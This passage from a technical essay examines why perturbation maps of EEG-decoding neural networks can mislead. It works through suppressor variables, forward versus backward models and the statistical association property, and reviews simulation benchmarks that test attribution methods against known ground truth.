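A correct map can also look implausible. *What does my network learn?* (2025) proposes an interpretability score for networks, based on the correlation between a person's EEG and the features that two attribution methods highlight. Networks whose maps resemble the data therefore score higher. If a network used an electrode only to subtract noise, an accurate map should highlight that electrode even if nothing related to the task happens there, and this would lower the score. Similarly, the positive alpha values on the right side in the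 2017 study describe the network correctly but have the opposite sign to the change in the data.

### Comparisons with untrained networks

Comparing a trained network's map with an untrained network's can show how much of the map comes from the architecture. Schirrmeister and colleagues made this comparison for the companion maps but did not report one for the perturbation maps. The later studies of error decoding, robots and pathological EEG did not report one for their perturbation maps either.

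This probably matters little for the signed scalp maps of hand movements. There is no reason to expect random weights to favour the left motor cortex for the right hand and the right for the left, and their effects should largely cancel in an average over 14 people. It matters more for results based on absolute values, which can't cancel. The architecture could raise or lower parts of the frequency profile, for example because short filters respond differently to slow and fast oscillations. It is much less likely to produce three peaks at the same frequencies as the peaks in the accuracy of common spatial patterns.

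### The case for brain mapping

Schirrmeister and colleagues also hoped that the maps could help to locate brain activity, mainly because the high gamma maps were more focal than the class differences in the data. To them, this suggests that network maps might locate activity more precisely than conventional EEG analysis. They see particular promise in tasks where researchers don't yet know which features matter. The deep network made somewhat different mistakes from the shallow network and the older method, which they take as a hint that networks may find new features.

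Volume conduction inevitably makes the class differences look diffuse, but a network's map could be focal simply because the network relies on the few electrodes with the clearest signal and largely ignores the rest. Those electrodes need not lie directly above the source. Showing that the maps locate activity better would require comparing them with an independent measurement of where it occurs, such as recordings from inside the skull. Schirrmeister and colleagues compared them only with other maps from the same EEG.

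It is also hard to judge whether maps for less familiar tasks are plausible. Physiologists already know roughly where the activity for hand movements should be, so maps of those movements can be checked against that knowledge but add little to it. In a task where nobody knows which features matter, a map could reveal something new, but there would be no established pattern to compare it with.

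## Why a map of the network is not a map of the data

In the 2017 maps, more alpha over the right motor cortex raised the network's score for right-hand movement, even though alpha there decreased during that movement in the data. Schirrmeister and colleagues suggested that the network reduces shared noise, but didn't test this.

### Two electrodes with shared noise

Suppose that the alpha amplitudes at the two motor electrodes in each trial are

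C3 = d − s and C4 = d.

Here s is 1 if the person moves the right hand and 0 otherwise, so moving the right hand lowers alpha at C3 by 1 and does not change it at C4. The background level d reaches both electrodes equally and varies from trial to trial for reasons unrelated to the movement.

C4 alone is useless for decoding, and C3 alone is not much better, because the background hides the drop. A reading of 9 at C3 could come from a right-hand trial with a background of 10 or a different kind of trial with a background of 9. If the background d is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, and half of the trials are right-hand trials, the best guess from C3 is correct about 60% of the time. With both electrodes, the guess is always correct, because C4 − C3 = s.

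A network that has learned this subtraction has a weight of −1 on C3 and +1 on C4. In a linear network, the perturbation map is the weight vector divided by its length, here √2, so the map shows −0.71 at C3 and +0.71 at C4. In the data, the correlation with the movement is −0.24 at C3 and zero at C4.

*Perturbation Visualization* uses the same two electrodes to explain the effect. But real alpha decreases on both sides, so C4 is not independent of the movement. The table adds two variants that account for this. In the last one, n₁ and n₂ are independent noise of equal strength at the two electrodes.

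| Recordings | Alpha at C4 in right-hand trials | Map at C3 and C4 |
|---|---|---|
| C3 = d − s, C4 = d | Unchanged | −0.71, +0.71 |
| C3 = d − s, C4 = d − 0.2s | Lower | −0.71, +0.71 |
| C3 = n₁ − s, C4 = n₂ + s | Higher | −0.71, +0.71 |

The middle row resembles a comparison of right-hand movement with rest. Alpha falls at both electrodes, but subtracting C3 from C4 still removes the background and leaves 0.8s. The map is positive at C4 even though the movement lowers alpha there.

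The bottom row resembles a comparison of right-hand trials with left-hand trials. Moving the left hand lowers alpha at C4 more than moving the right hand does, so alpha at C4 is higher in right-hand trials. With no shared noise to remove, the network adds up two separate pieces of evidence, and the positive value at C4 reflects a real difference in the data.

The network in the 2017 study had to separate four classes, so noise reduction and a real difference between the hands could both contribute to its right-side value. The map can't show how much each contributes. The map is also the same whether alpha at C4 rises, falls or doesn't change.

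### Suppressor variables

In the top row of the table, C4 is a suppressor variable, a feature that is statistically independent of the target but helps prediction because the model can use it to subtract noise from another feature. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, note that older definitions partly contradict one another. Their own definition also covers features that carry some information about the target.

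A suppressor can get a larger value than the feature it helps. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels and two classes. The class means are +1.5 and −1.5 in channel 1, and both are zero in channel 2. The noise is Gaussian, with variance 1.02 in channel 1, variance 0.15 in channel 2, and covariance −0.30 between them.

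The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1 because the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. When channel 2 is 1 unit above its mean, the noise in channel 1 is on average 2 units below its own mean (−0.30/0.15 = −2). Adding twice channel 2 to channel 1 cancels this part of the noise and lowers the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42. The share of misclassified trials drops from about 7% to 1%.

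| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the class, in a sample | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Weight | 1 | 2 | |
| Value in a perturbation map | 0.45 | 0.89 | |

The perturbation map has its largest value in channel 2, but this doesn't show that channel 2 is the main site of the effect in the data. Part of that value comes from the units, since channel 2 varies much less than channel 1. Scaling the noise in each channel by that channel's standard deviation changes the values to 0.92 for channel 1 and 0.39 for channel 2, so channel 1 becomes the larger but channel 2 stays above zero.

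There is no upper limit to how far a suppressor can outrank an informative feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best weights for an informative feature and a suppressor whose noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. They scale the weight vector to length 1, so their weights are also the values in a perturbation map:

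r₁ = α and r₂ = −α · c · s₁/s₂, with α = 1/√(1 + (c · s₁/s₂)²).

The suppressor's value in the map depends entirely on the noise. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is five times s₂, the map shows 0.24 for the informative feature and −0.97 for the suppressor. If c is zero, the two values are 1 and 0.

Suppressors also occur outside brain recordings. In an example by Martin and Haufe, a doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The glucose reading is

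G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast (60 on average), Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has nothing to do with who has diabetes. But suppose the reading is 145. If the patient ate 60 units of carbohydrate, the probability of diabetes is about 99%. If the patient ate 100, the breakfast explains much of the reading, and the probability is only 15%. The best model therefore lowers its diabetes score as C rises, and a perturbation map of its score before the softmax would show 0.93 for glucose and −0.37 for carbohydrate. Taken as a statement about the world, the negative value would mean that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

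Glucose in this example is what causal researchers call a collider, a variable with two separate causes. The causes are independent, but anyone who knows the collider's value can learn about one cause from the other. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes suppressors in general as independent of the target but dependent on it given the other features. Likewise, C4 in the top row of the first table carries no information about the movement by itself, but adding it to the reading at C3 raises accuracy from 60% to 100%.

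### Forward and backward models

Haufe and colleagues explain such weights by distinguishing two kinds of model. A forward model says how the signal of interest produces the measurements. For the two electrodes with a shared background, it is

(C3, C4) = (−1, 0) · s + (1, 1) · d.

The weights on s, −1 and 0, are the activation pattern of the movement. They give the strength and sign of the signal in each channel. The background's pattern is 1 and 1.

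A backward model recovers the signal from the measurements. Here it is

s = (−1) · C3 + 1 · C4.

Every decoder, including the networks in the 2017 study, is a backward model. A perturbation map of a linear decoder shows its backward weights, up to a common factor.

Backward weights are hard to interpret because they must both preserve the signal and cancel the background. Multiplying the weights by the signal's pattern and adding up the products must give 1: (−1)(−1) + (1)(0) = 1. The same calculation with the background's pattern must give 0: (−1)(1) + (1)(1) = 0. The weight on C4 is nonzero only because the background must be cancelled, but you can't tell this from the weight alone.

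A change in the noise can therefore change the map even if the effect of the movement stays the same. Suppose the background reaches C4 at only half strength, so that C4 = 0.5d. The best decoder is now 2 · C4 − C3, and the map shows −0.45 at C3 and +0.89 at C4. The activation pattern of the movement is still −1 at C3 and 0 at C4.

Haufe and colleagues report that this kind of instability is common. They often get considerably different backward weights from recordings of the same person in the same session, while the activation patterns stay fairly stable. They therefore consider averaging activation patterns more justified than averaging backward weights. The same problem affects the group maps in the 2017 study, which average the maps of 14 people. If the noise differs between people, their maps can differ even if their brains respond to the movement in the same way.

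The channels in these models can also be time windows or frequencies. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, a classifier tells trials with a stimulus from trials without one by subtracting the activity before the stimulus from the activity after it. Both time windows get large weights, although the activity before the stimulus can't contain a response to it. A voltage map of such a classifier would show strong correlations before the stimulus, and a reader might take them for anticipation. The same thing could happen between frequencies. If muscle tension raises all amplitudes above 40 Hz, a network could subtract the amplitude at 50 Hz from high gamma, and the map would show an effect at 50 Hz unrelated to the movement.

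### The statistical association property

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) turns the concern about suppressors into a formal requirement. A feature attribution method has the statistical association property if a significant non-zero score for a feature always indicates that the feature is statistically associated with the target. This rules out credit for features that are independent of the target, but a method can meet the requirement without crediting every associated feature.

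The perturbation map lacks this property. C4 = d is a counterexample, since it is independent of the movement but gets a value of 0.71.

This is not a rare coincidence. If the noise is Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ in two classes, and δ lists the differences between the class means, the weights of the best linear decoder are proportional to

w = Σ⁻¹δ.

A feature with the same mean in both classes has a zero in δ, but multiplying by Σ⁻¹ mixes the features, so its weight can still be nonzero. The weight is certain to be zero only if the feature's noise is uncorrelated with the noise in all the other features. Otherwise, it is zero only if the contributions from the informative features cancel exactly. Electrodes pick up many of the same sources, so their noise is almost always correlated.

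A significance test doesn't show whether C4 is associated with the movement. It correctly shows that the network responds to C4, since the value there is not a chance result of too few perturbations and gets closer to 0.71 as their number grows. Making the noise smaller doesn't show whether C4 is associated with the movement either.

These proofs concern linear decoders, but a nonlinear network can also learn to subtract one amplitude from another. If it does so on most training trials, the suppressor will have a nonzero average slope and appear on the map.

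The map still allows some inference about the data. Haufe and colleagues (2013) conclude that if a linear classifier can recover the signal from two channels and gives weight to both, the signal is present in at least one of them. So if a scalp map has strong values on both sides of the head, the task affects the recording at one or more of those electrodes, but not necessarily on both sides.

### Informative features with a value of zero

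A map can also miss features that carry information about the target. In 2013, Haufe and colleagues gave the example of a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide where to cut. The surgeon could cut into the wrong areas and miss the right ones.

Suppose that s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that two channels record

x₁ = s + e₁ and x₂ = s + e₁ + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise with a variance of 1. Channel 2 could be an electrode further from the source, which picks up everything that channel 1 does plus some noise of its own. Its correlation with s is 0.58, compared with 0.71 for channel 1, so both are clearly informative. But channel 2 adds nothing for a decoder that already has channel 1. The best weights are 1 and 0, and so are the values in the map. More training data won't change this, because ignoring channel 2 is the best thing a linear decoder can do.

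If two channels always record the same value, a decoder may also arbitrarily ignore one of them. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the example of the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example. It uses health survey data from 25,535 people to predict whether a person would die within five years. The linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. A method that measures only how the model responds to its inputs gave body mass index no importance. A method that accounts for correlations in the data gave it some, because body mass index is correlated with the other features.

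The network may make little use of electrodes that repeat what their neighbours record, so a blank area on a scalp map is not evidence that nothing happens there during the task.

Researchers often try to make a model easier to interpret by using training methods that push most weights to zero, but these methods tend to make this problem worse because they favour one feature out of a group of similar ones. They also don't remove suppressors. As the example with C3 and C4 shows, a model with only two non-zero weights can still have one of them on a suppressor.

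### Changing an input and changing the world

In their 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues discuss an even simpler case, in which

X₁ = Y − X₂,

and X₂ is independent of the target Y. The best model is the sum X₁ + X₂, which always equals Y. It has a weight of 1 on both features, so a perturbation map would show 0.71 for each.

Suppose that Y is 5 and X₂ is 2, so X₁ is 3. There are two ways to raise X₂ from 2 to 3:

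- **Change the number that goes into the model.** X₁ stays at 3, and the output rises from 5 to 6.
- **Change the real quantity behind X₂, before anyone measures anything.** X₁ falls to 2, because X₂ is one of its causes. The output stays at 5.

A perturbation map measures the effect of changing the input. In this case, the effect of changing X₂ alone never occurs in reality, because X₂ can't change without changing X₁ as well. The output is also statistically independent of X₂. Haufe and colleagues therefore question what it means to say that a model "uses" such a feature.

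The two electrodes with a shared background work in the same way. If the person gets drowsy and the background rises by 3, both amplitudes rise by 3 and the score doesn't change. Artificially adding 3 to the C4 amplitude alone raises the score by 3. However, some real events resemble this artificial change. A source directly under C4 may hardly reach C3, and if it gets stronger for a reason unrelated to the movement, the score for the right hand will rise.

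A source's effect on a linear decoder's output is the sum, over channels, of its activation pattern times the decoder's weights. The background in the example has an effect of (1)(−1) + (1)(1) = 0. A source that reaches C4 at full strength and C3 at a tenth of it has an effect of (0.1)(−1) + (1)(1) = 0.9. The perturbation map provides only the weights. Calculating the effect also requires the activation patterns, which come from the forward model and depend on the head and the sources.

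Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers that go into the algorithm by giving them different symbols. The inputs cause the output regardless of how the true features affect one another. They stress that this claim applies only to the "technical input / output system".

The 2017 paper describes its maps as showing causal effects. Because the noise is random, this is correct in the technical sense that changing the amplitude at certain electrodes changes the network's output.

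But Schirrmeister and colleagues also refer to "causal contributions of motor cortical gamma band activity" to decoding. The experiment doesn't support this wording, because it changed the numbers at electrodes, not activity in the motor cortex. A real change in cortical activity would reach several electrodes at once, and its effect on the score would depend on the weights at all of them.

Even a proven association in the recordings would not show whether the brain activity at an electrode helps to cause the movement. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) gives rules for which causal statements such data can support. The rules depend on whether the experiment studies reactions to a stimulus or brain activity that leads to a response, and on whether the model is an encoding model (a forward model of a known target) or a decoding model.

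### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Researchers disagree about whether giving a suppressor a high score is a mistake. If the purpose of an explanation is to describe the model, it isn't, because the network does respond to C4 and a score of zero would be wrong. If the electrode at C4 comes loose and its reading freezes at the average, accuracy in the example falls from 100% to 60%. An engineer who had removed C4 from the list of important features because it is independent of the movement would not expect this drop.

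Janzing and colleagues defend this view for Shapley values, which can be computed with or without accounting for the correlations between features. In their example with two identical features, accounting for the correlation gives half the credit to the feature the function doesn't use. They regard this as an error and recommend ignoring the correlation.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the application, and they test this with two examples:

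- **Loans.** They trained a model to predict who would default on a loan. They then ranked each applicant's features by importance and set up to ten of them, in that order, to the average value. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the method that ignores correlations. Applicants want to know how this particular model will react, so the explanation should be true to the model.
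- **Genes.** They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model picked only some genes out of each correlated group. The method that respects correlations found more of the 40 genes. Biologists care about the disease and not about one particular model, so the explanation should be true to the data.

The perturbation map describes the model rather than the data. For a linear model, the map shows the weight of each feature. The Shapley value that ignores correlations between features uses the same weights, multiplying each one by the feature's distance from its average.

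An attribution that is true to the data in Chen and colleagues' sense fixes only one of the map's two errors. It assigns credit to informative features that the model doesn't use, but it doesn't remove credit from suppressors. Wilming and colleagues computed both versions of the Shapley value for their example with an informative feature and a suppressor, and the suppressor gets a non-zero value in both whenever the noise is correlated.

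In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know which inputs a model uses, for example to drop the others. But they argue that the purposes people usually have for explanations all require facts about the data.

When someone checks a model for faults, a large weight on a frontal electrode, close to the eyes, can mean either that the network decodes eye movements, which would be a fault, or that it uses the electrode to remove them from its output. Suppose the voltage is e at the frontal electrode and 0.3e − s at C3, where s is the task signal and e is an unrelated eye signal. The best decoder is then 0.3 times the frontal voltage minus the voltage at C3, which cancels e. Its map is 0.29 at the frontal electrode and −0.96 at C3. A network that decodes glances towards the moving hand could have exactly the same map. Taking away the frontal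 electrode would remove an artefact from that network, but it would make the first decoder worse and more sensitive to eye movements. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about hiring, where a model may give weight to a protected attribute, such as sex, solely to remove its influence on other features.

The same problem arises when researchers use a map to make scientific discoveries. If the map highlights an unexpected electrode, they want to know whether the task affects the activity there. If that electrode is a suppressor, they would run follow-up experiments in the wrong place.

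Explanations can also suggest what to change in the world, but a change that improves the model's output may not improve the real outcome. For example, treating a symptom can lower a model's estimate of disease risk without affecting the disease. The loan example of Chen and colleagues has the same limitation, because they measured how far the predicted risk fell, not whether the applicants would have repaid their loans.

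This reply is convincing for most uses of perturbation maps in EEG research. Of the aims behind the 2017 maps, only understanding how the networks behave concerns the model alone. Verifying that the networks use brain signals requires connecting the model to the recordings. Mapping the brain requires this too, and also requires connecting the recordings to sources in the brain.

The statistical association property does not fully specify what an explanation should contain, though, because it considers one feature at a time and some features are informative only together. Martin and Haufe give the example of a target that is the product of two independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. As in the toy example of Gjølbye and colleagues, neither feature is associated with the target by itself, so a method with the property would have to give both a score of zero.

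Martin and Haufe conclude that one needs to know the causes behind the data to tell such features from suppressors. Their method examines each feature while setting the others to fixed values in a causal model, instead of merely observing them. In the diabetes example, setting the glucose level by intervention breaks its link with breakfast and diabetes, so the method no longer credits carbohydrate. It still credits the two features of the product. But a researcher has to supply the causal model. For EEG, this would mean stating which sources reach which electrodes and which of those sources the movement affects, and that is largely what researchers hope to learn from the recordings.

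## Simulations in which the right answer is known

The two-electrode examples prove that a suppressor can outrank an informative feature, but they don't show how often this happens. Nobody can count such errors in real recordings, because nobody knows for certain which features carry information about the target. In a simulation, the researcher plants the signal and so knows which features carry this information (the ground truth). Any other feature with a high score is a false positive.

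None of the simulations below computed a perturbation map, and it seems that no published simulation has. Two of them tested the weights of linear models, which are equivalent to the map because a linear model's perturbation map is its weight vector divided by a constant. The others tested methods less closely related to the map.

### Linear images with a distractor

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* uses images of 8 × 8 pixels that belong to two classes. Each image is the sum of three parts:

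- The signal is a blob in the upper left corner and a blob of opposite sign in the lower left. Both change sign with the class.
- The distractor consists of blobs in the upper left and upper right. Its strength varies at random, whatever the class.
- The rest is Gaussian noise that is correlated between pixels.

The upper right is a suppressor, which a model can use to remove the distractor from the upper left. The experiment has 100 datasets of 1,000 images for each of five signal strengths, from no signal to a signal that allows near-perfect classification. The models are logistic regressions.

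The main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel gets a higher absolute score than a randomly chosen uninformative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

As the signal got stronger, LIME and two versions of permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. Shapley values did moderately well, as did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output backwards and divides it among the inputs. Only methods that estimate activation patterns, the weights of the forward model, came close to 1.

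The model weights also gave the upper right corner substantial values, even at the strongest signal, as a perturbation map would have. Still, a perturbation map would not have been among the worst methods. In a comparison of neural-network methods on single images, the plain gradient, which equals the weights in a linear model, came third behind two pattern-based methods. In theory, LIME should also give the same values as the weights. Its low score may come from its settings, which select the features with the highest weights.

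A version with three pixels shows how large the effect on a perturbation map can be. Let y be the class (+1 or −1) and d a distractor with a variance of 1, and let

upper left = y + d + e₁, lower left = −y + e₂, upper right = d + e₃,

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are independent noise. The map of the best linear decoder depends on the variance of this noise:

| Variance of the independent noise | Upper left | Lower left | Upper right |
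|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | −0.74 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 0.53 | −0.80 | −0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | −0.82 | −0.39 |

The signal is equally strong in both left pixels throughout. When there is little independent noise, the upper right pixel measures the distractor accurately, so the decoder relies on it almost as much as on the upper left one.

### Signals planted in a resting recording

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) provide the main evidence that the problem can be small, in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*. They argue that Haufe and colleagues' examples are specific cases with weak signals, and wanted to see what happens when the signal is stronger or more widespread.

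The simulations used five minutes of resting activity from electrodes inside the skull of one epilepsy patient. Cleaning left 38 channels and 116 trials. The trials were randomly assigned to two made-up conditions, 60 to A and 56 to B. The patient had no task, so the conditions differed only by chance. A smoothed step, about a second long, was then added to the power at 70–170 Hz in the A trials. The number of channels with a step varied from 2 to 38 and the signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 8, giving 285 combinations.

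This ratio compares the height of the step with the fluctuations in the average B trial, which are smaller than those in a single trial. In real recordings from someone looking at human faces, a ratio of about 5 corresponded to a rise in power of only half a standard deviation of the baseline. But the step lasts the whole second, so a classifier can average over it.

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda trained two kinds of linear classifier, a support vector machine (SVM) and sparse multiple kernel learning. The SVM places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest trials of both. Sparse multiple kernel learning treats each channel as a group and tends to use only a few groups. The researchers ranked the channels by their contribution to each classifier. For the SVM, a channel's contribution is its average absolute weight over time.

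Both classifiers produced false positives, but only when the signal was weak. Sparse multiple kernel learning produced fewer than the SVM. In most combinations, channels without a planted signal were unlikely to be among the top ten, especially when the signal was strong and widespread.

Testing each channel separately, which researchers often treat as the reference for judging a weight map, also produced errors. It found every planted channel in 60% of the combinations, but at ratios above 4 it flagged some channels that had no signal. The correction for multiple tests limits the share of false positives among all detections, so it allows a few when there are many true detections.

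These results show that a weight map can be a good guide to the data under realistic noise. They don't give a general error rate, for several reasons:

- All 285 combinations use the same patient's recording, so any peculiarity of its noise affects all of them.
- The top-ten criterion becomes easy to meet when the signal is widespread. If 36 of the 38 channels carry it, at most two of the top ten can be wrong.
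- The simulation did not vary how strongly the noise is correlated between channels, which is what creates suppressors. High-frequency power inside the skull is probably much less correlated between channels than alpha on the scalp.

Real tasks can also fall within the range where false positives occur. In the recordings Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda examined, typically only 2–20% of the channels responded selectively to faces, and estimated ratios ranged from −4 to 10. They acknowledge that it is hard to know which combination of strength and spread applies to a given recording.

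### Nonlinear problems and correlated backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the image benchmark to nonlinear problems. Their images have 64 × 64 pixels and contain one or both of two shapes made of four blocks, a T and an L. There are four problems:

- **Linear.** One class has a T near the top left, and the other has an L near the bottom right.
- **Multiplicative.** The shapes are in the same places but scale the background instead of adding to it.
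- **Moving.** Either shape can appear anywhere, rotated by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- **XOR.** Every image has both shapes. In one class they are both brighter or both darker than the background, and in the other class one is brighter and one is darker.

Each problem has three versions, with a background of white noise (independent between pixels), smoothed noise (correlated between neighbouring pixels) or photographs. Each dataset has 40,000 images. Clark, Wilming and Haufe trained logistic regressions, fully connected networks and convolutional networks, and applied 16 attribution methods to correctly classified images. They measured what share of the total importance fell on the shapes, and how far the importance would have to be moved across the image to match them.

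Explanations were usually worse with smoothed noise than with white noise, but the models were often more accurate. In the linear problem, logistic regression classified 89.7% of the images correctly with white noise and 100% with smoothed noise, even though the signal had a smaller weight in the smoothed images (0.02 instead of 0.03). The pixels around a shape act as suppressors, which both improves the classification and attracts false attributions.

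The size of the effect is less certain because the signal's weight differed between backgrounds in most of the problems. The drop was clearest for the moving shapes, but the weight there was 0.575 with white noise and 0.375 with smoothed noise, so the weaker signal may account for part of the drop.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe also scored baselines that ignore the model. One of them, a Laplace filter that marks sharp edges, beat nearly all the attribution methods in the moving and XOR problems when the noise was smoothed. This is partly because the shapes had fairly sharp edges, which stand out against a smooth background. But the attribution methods should still do better than the filter, because they examine the model.

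No attribution method was best overall. Two pattern-based methods did well in the linear and XOR problems but were weaker when the shapes moved, because they tend to show the average pattern of a class and a moving shape has no fixed pattern. Networks with similar accuracy also produced very different explanations. *What does my network learn?* reports the same for real EEG, where two convolutional networks decoded responses to pictures and sounds about equally well, but gradient-based methods highlighted different features in each. An error rate measured with one architecture therefore may not hold for another.

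A perturbation map pooled over all images would fail on most of these problems for a different reason. In the multiplicative and XOR problems with noise backgrounds, reversing the sign of every pixel leaves the class unchanged, so the slopes cancel, as they do for the product of two signals, and the pooled map would be blank. For the moving shapes, pooling would smear the map over the whole image. Only the linear problem could produce a pooled map with recognisable shapes. *XAI-TRIS* scores explanations of single images, so its results are little help in judging this kind of failure. The same applies to the results of Gjølbye and colleagues, who reused these images and added brain scans with artificial lesions.

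### Watermarks and salience

An attribution method may highlight a feature that is neither informative nor a suppressor, just because it stands out. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images have a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half the images of each animal have it, and in the third version none do.

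They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The AUROC now measures classification. It is the probability that a network gives a random dog image a higher "dog" score than a random cat image.

| Training images | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
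| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the confounded networks relied on the watermark as a sign of a dog. If attribution methods reveal this kind of reliance, they should give the watermark much more importance in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones.

The five methods that Clark and colleagues tested barely distinguished networks trained on the confounded version of the data from those trained on the balanced version. Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of pixels in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 if the test image had a watermark and about 1 if it didn't, whichever version the network had trained on. The presence of the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio (R²), while the training version explained only 2–3%.

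They conclude that the salience of structures in the test image drives attributions, largely independently of the model. The evidence is strong that these methods can't distinguish an informative watermark from an uninformative one. It is weaker for the claim that the model hardly matters:

- If the networks trained without watermarks are included, the training version explains 8–31% of the variation. These networks gave the watermark the most importance.
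- Those networks do react to watermarks, since their AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.85 or 0.87 when the test images contain them. A high score on the watermark can therefore be a correct description of the network.
- The balanced networks may have learned to subtract the watermark from the animal behind it, which would make it a suppressor.

A further experiment by Clark and colleagues is harder to explain in this way. They reversed the coding of brightness, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and trained the networks again. The pictures looked the same and the networks did equally well, but two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP, gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present. These methods roughly multiply the network's sensitivity to a pixel by the pixel's value, so a bright watermark coded with low numbers gets a low score.

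Another experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, gave a similar result for the brightness of whole images. The AUROC of networks that had learned to use brightness fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer indicated the class. But four of the five methods assigned brightness an importance that depended mainly on how bright the test image was, regardless of what the network had learned.

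A perturbation map with additive noise is less susceptible to this problem, because it estimates slopes without multiplying them by the input. Reversing the coding of a feature would change the sign of its correlation but not the size. A map with multiplicative noise is more susceptible, because it weights each slope by the amplitude.

### Simulated EEG

The image benchmarks lack the mixing of sources that shapes scalp recordings. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, simulated it with a detailed model of the head. They placed a signal at a chosen source in the brain, added noise from many other sources, and computed the voltages at 62 electrodes. They trained a convolutional network on each of three tasks:

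| What differs between the classes | Classes | Accuracy, strongest signal | Accuracy, weakest signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, sign or source of a voltage deflection | 4 | 99.5% | 73.7% |
| Frequency band of a short burst | 4 | 98.0% | 42.0% |
| Side of the brain | 2 | 99.0% | 71.7% |

They compared 12 methods that work backwards through the network and measured how much of the attribution fell where the signal was. They also randomized the class labels or the network's weights and checked whether the explanations changed as they should.

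DeepLift, which compares the network's response to a trial with its response to a reference input, did best overall. LRP and the gradient multiplied by the input were close behind. Grad-CAM located the signal well on the scalp but poorly in time. Saliency, the plain gradient at one trial, was often accurate, but its maps changed little after randomization. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal therefore advise caution with it, although it was the most common method in the EEG studies they reviewed.

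The saliency result is the most relevant here because the perturbation map averages gradients over many noisy trials. It doesn't apply directly, though, because a map of a single trial can follow the shape of that trial whatever the network has learned, while averaging signed slopes over trials removes much of what is specific to each one. The same randomization test would be easy to run on a perturbation map.

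This simulation can't show how often suppressors cause false positives on the scalp. Volume conduction carries the signal from every planted source to all 62 electrodes to some extent, so no electrode counts as uninformative. The frequency task doesn't test whether a method finds the right frequency, because a method passes by highlighting the stretch of time that contains the burst. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal suggested perturbation methods such as the one from 2017 for finding the relevant frequencies, but did not test them.

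A newer simulation does test whether attributions identify the correct frequencies. Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026), in *EEG-PRISM*, convert attributions for voltages into attributions for frequencies and brain sources. They simulated 400 recordings with 32 electrodes, in which the class determines the frequency band of a source at a random location. Across five networks and up to four attribution methods, the highest-scoring band was correct in 94–100% of cases. The method placed the source in the correct one of five brain regions in 60–69% of cases, compared with 20% by guessing.

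The task was trivial for all five networks, and the band containing the class's oscillation also had the strongest planted activity. A method that picked the strongest rhythm without using the network might have done just as well. The same problem affects the locations, because each source's score includes its estimated activity as a factor. A harder test would add a strong rhythm unrelated to the class and check whether the method excludes it.

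Tests on simulated EEG have also shown that the importance weights a network learns during training can be misleading. In *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) removed each of seven features in turn, retrained the network and measured the loss of accuracy. The learned weights tended to rank the features in the opposite order to these losses (correlations of about −0.6).

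### What determines the size of the error

The results of the two linear studies seem to conflict. Suppressors kept substantial weights in the images even when classification was nearly perfect, but false positives disappeared from the planted recordings once the signal was strong. Differences in noise correlation, signal strength and the number of features that carry the signal probably explain most of this.

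Suppose that p electrodes have equally strong noise, that the noise at any two of them has a correlation of ρ, and that k electrodes carry the signal equally. For the best linear decoder, the value at an uninformative electrode in the perturbation map, divided by the value at an informative one, has the size

ρk / (1 + ρ(p − k − 1)).

With 38 electrodes, this gives:

| Electrodes with the signal | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
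|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0 | 1.76 | 3.33 | 3.70 |

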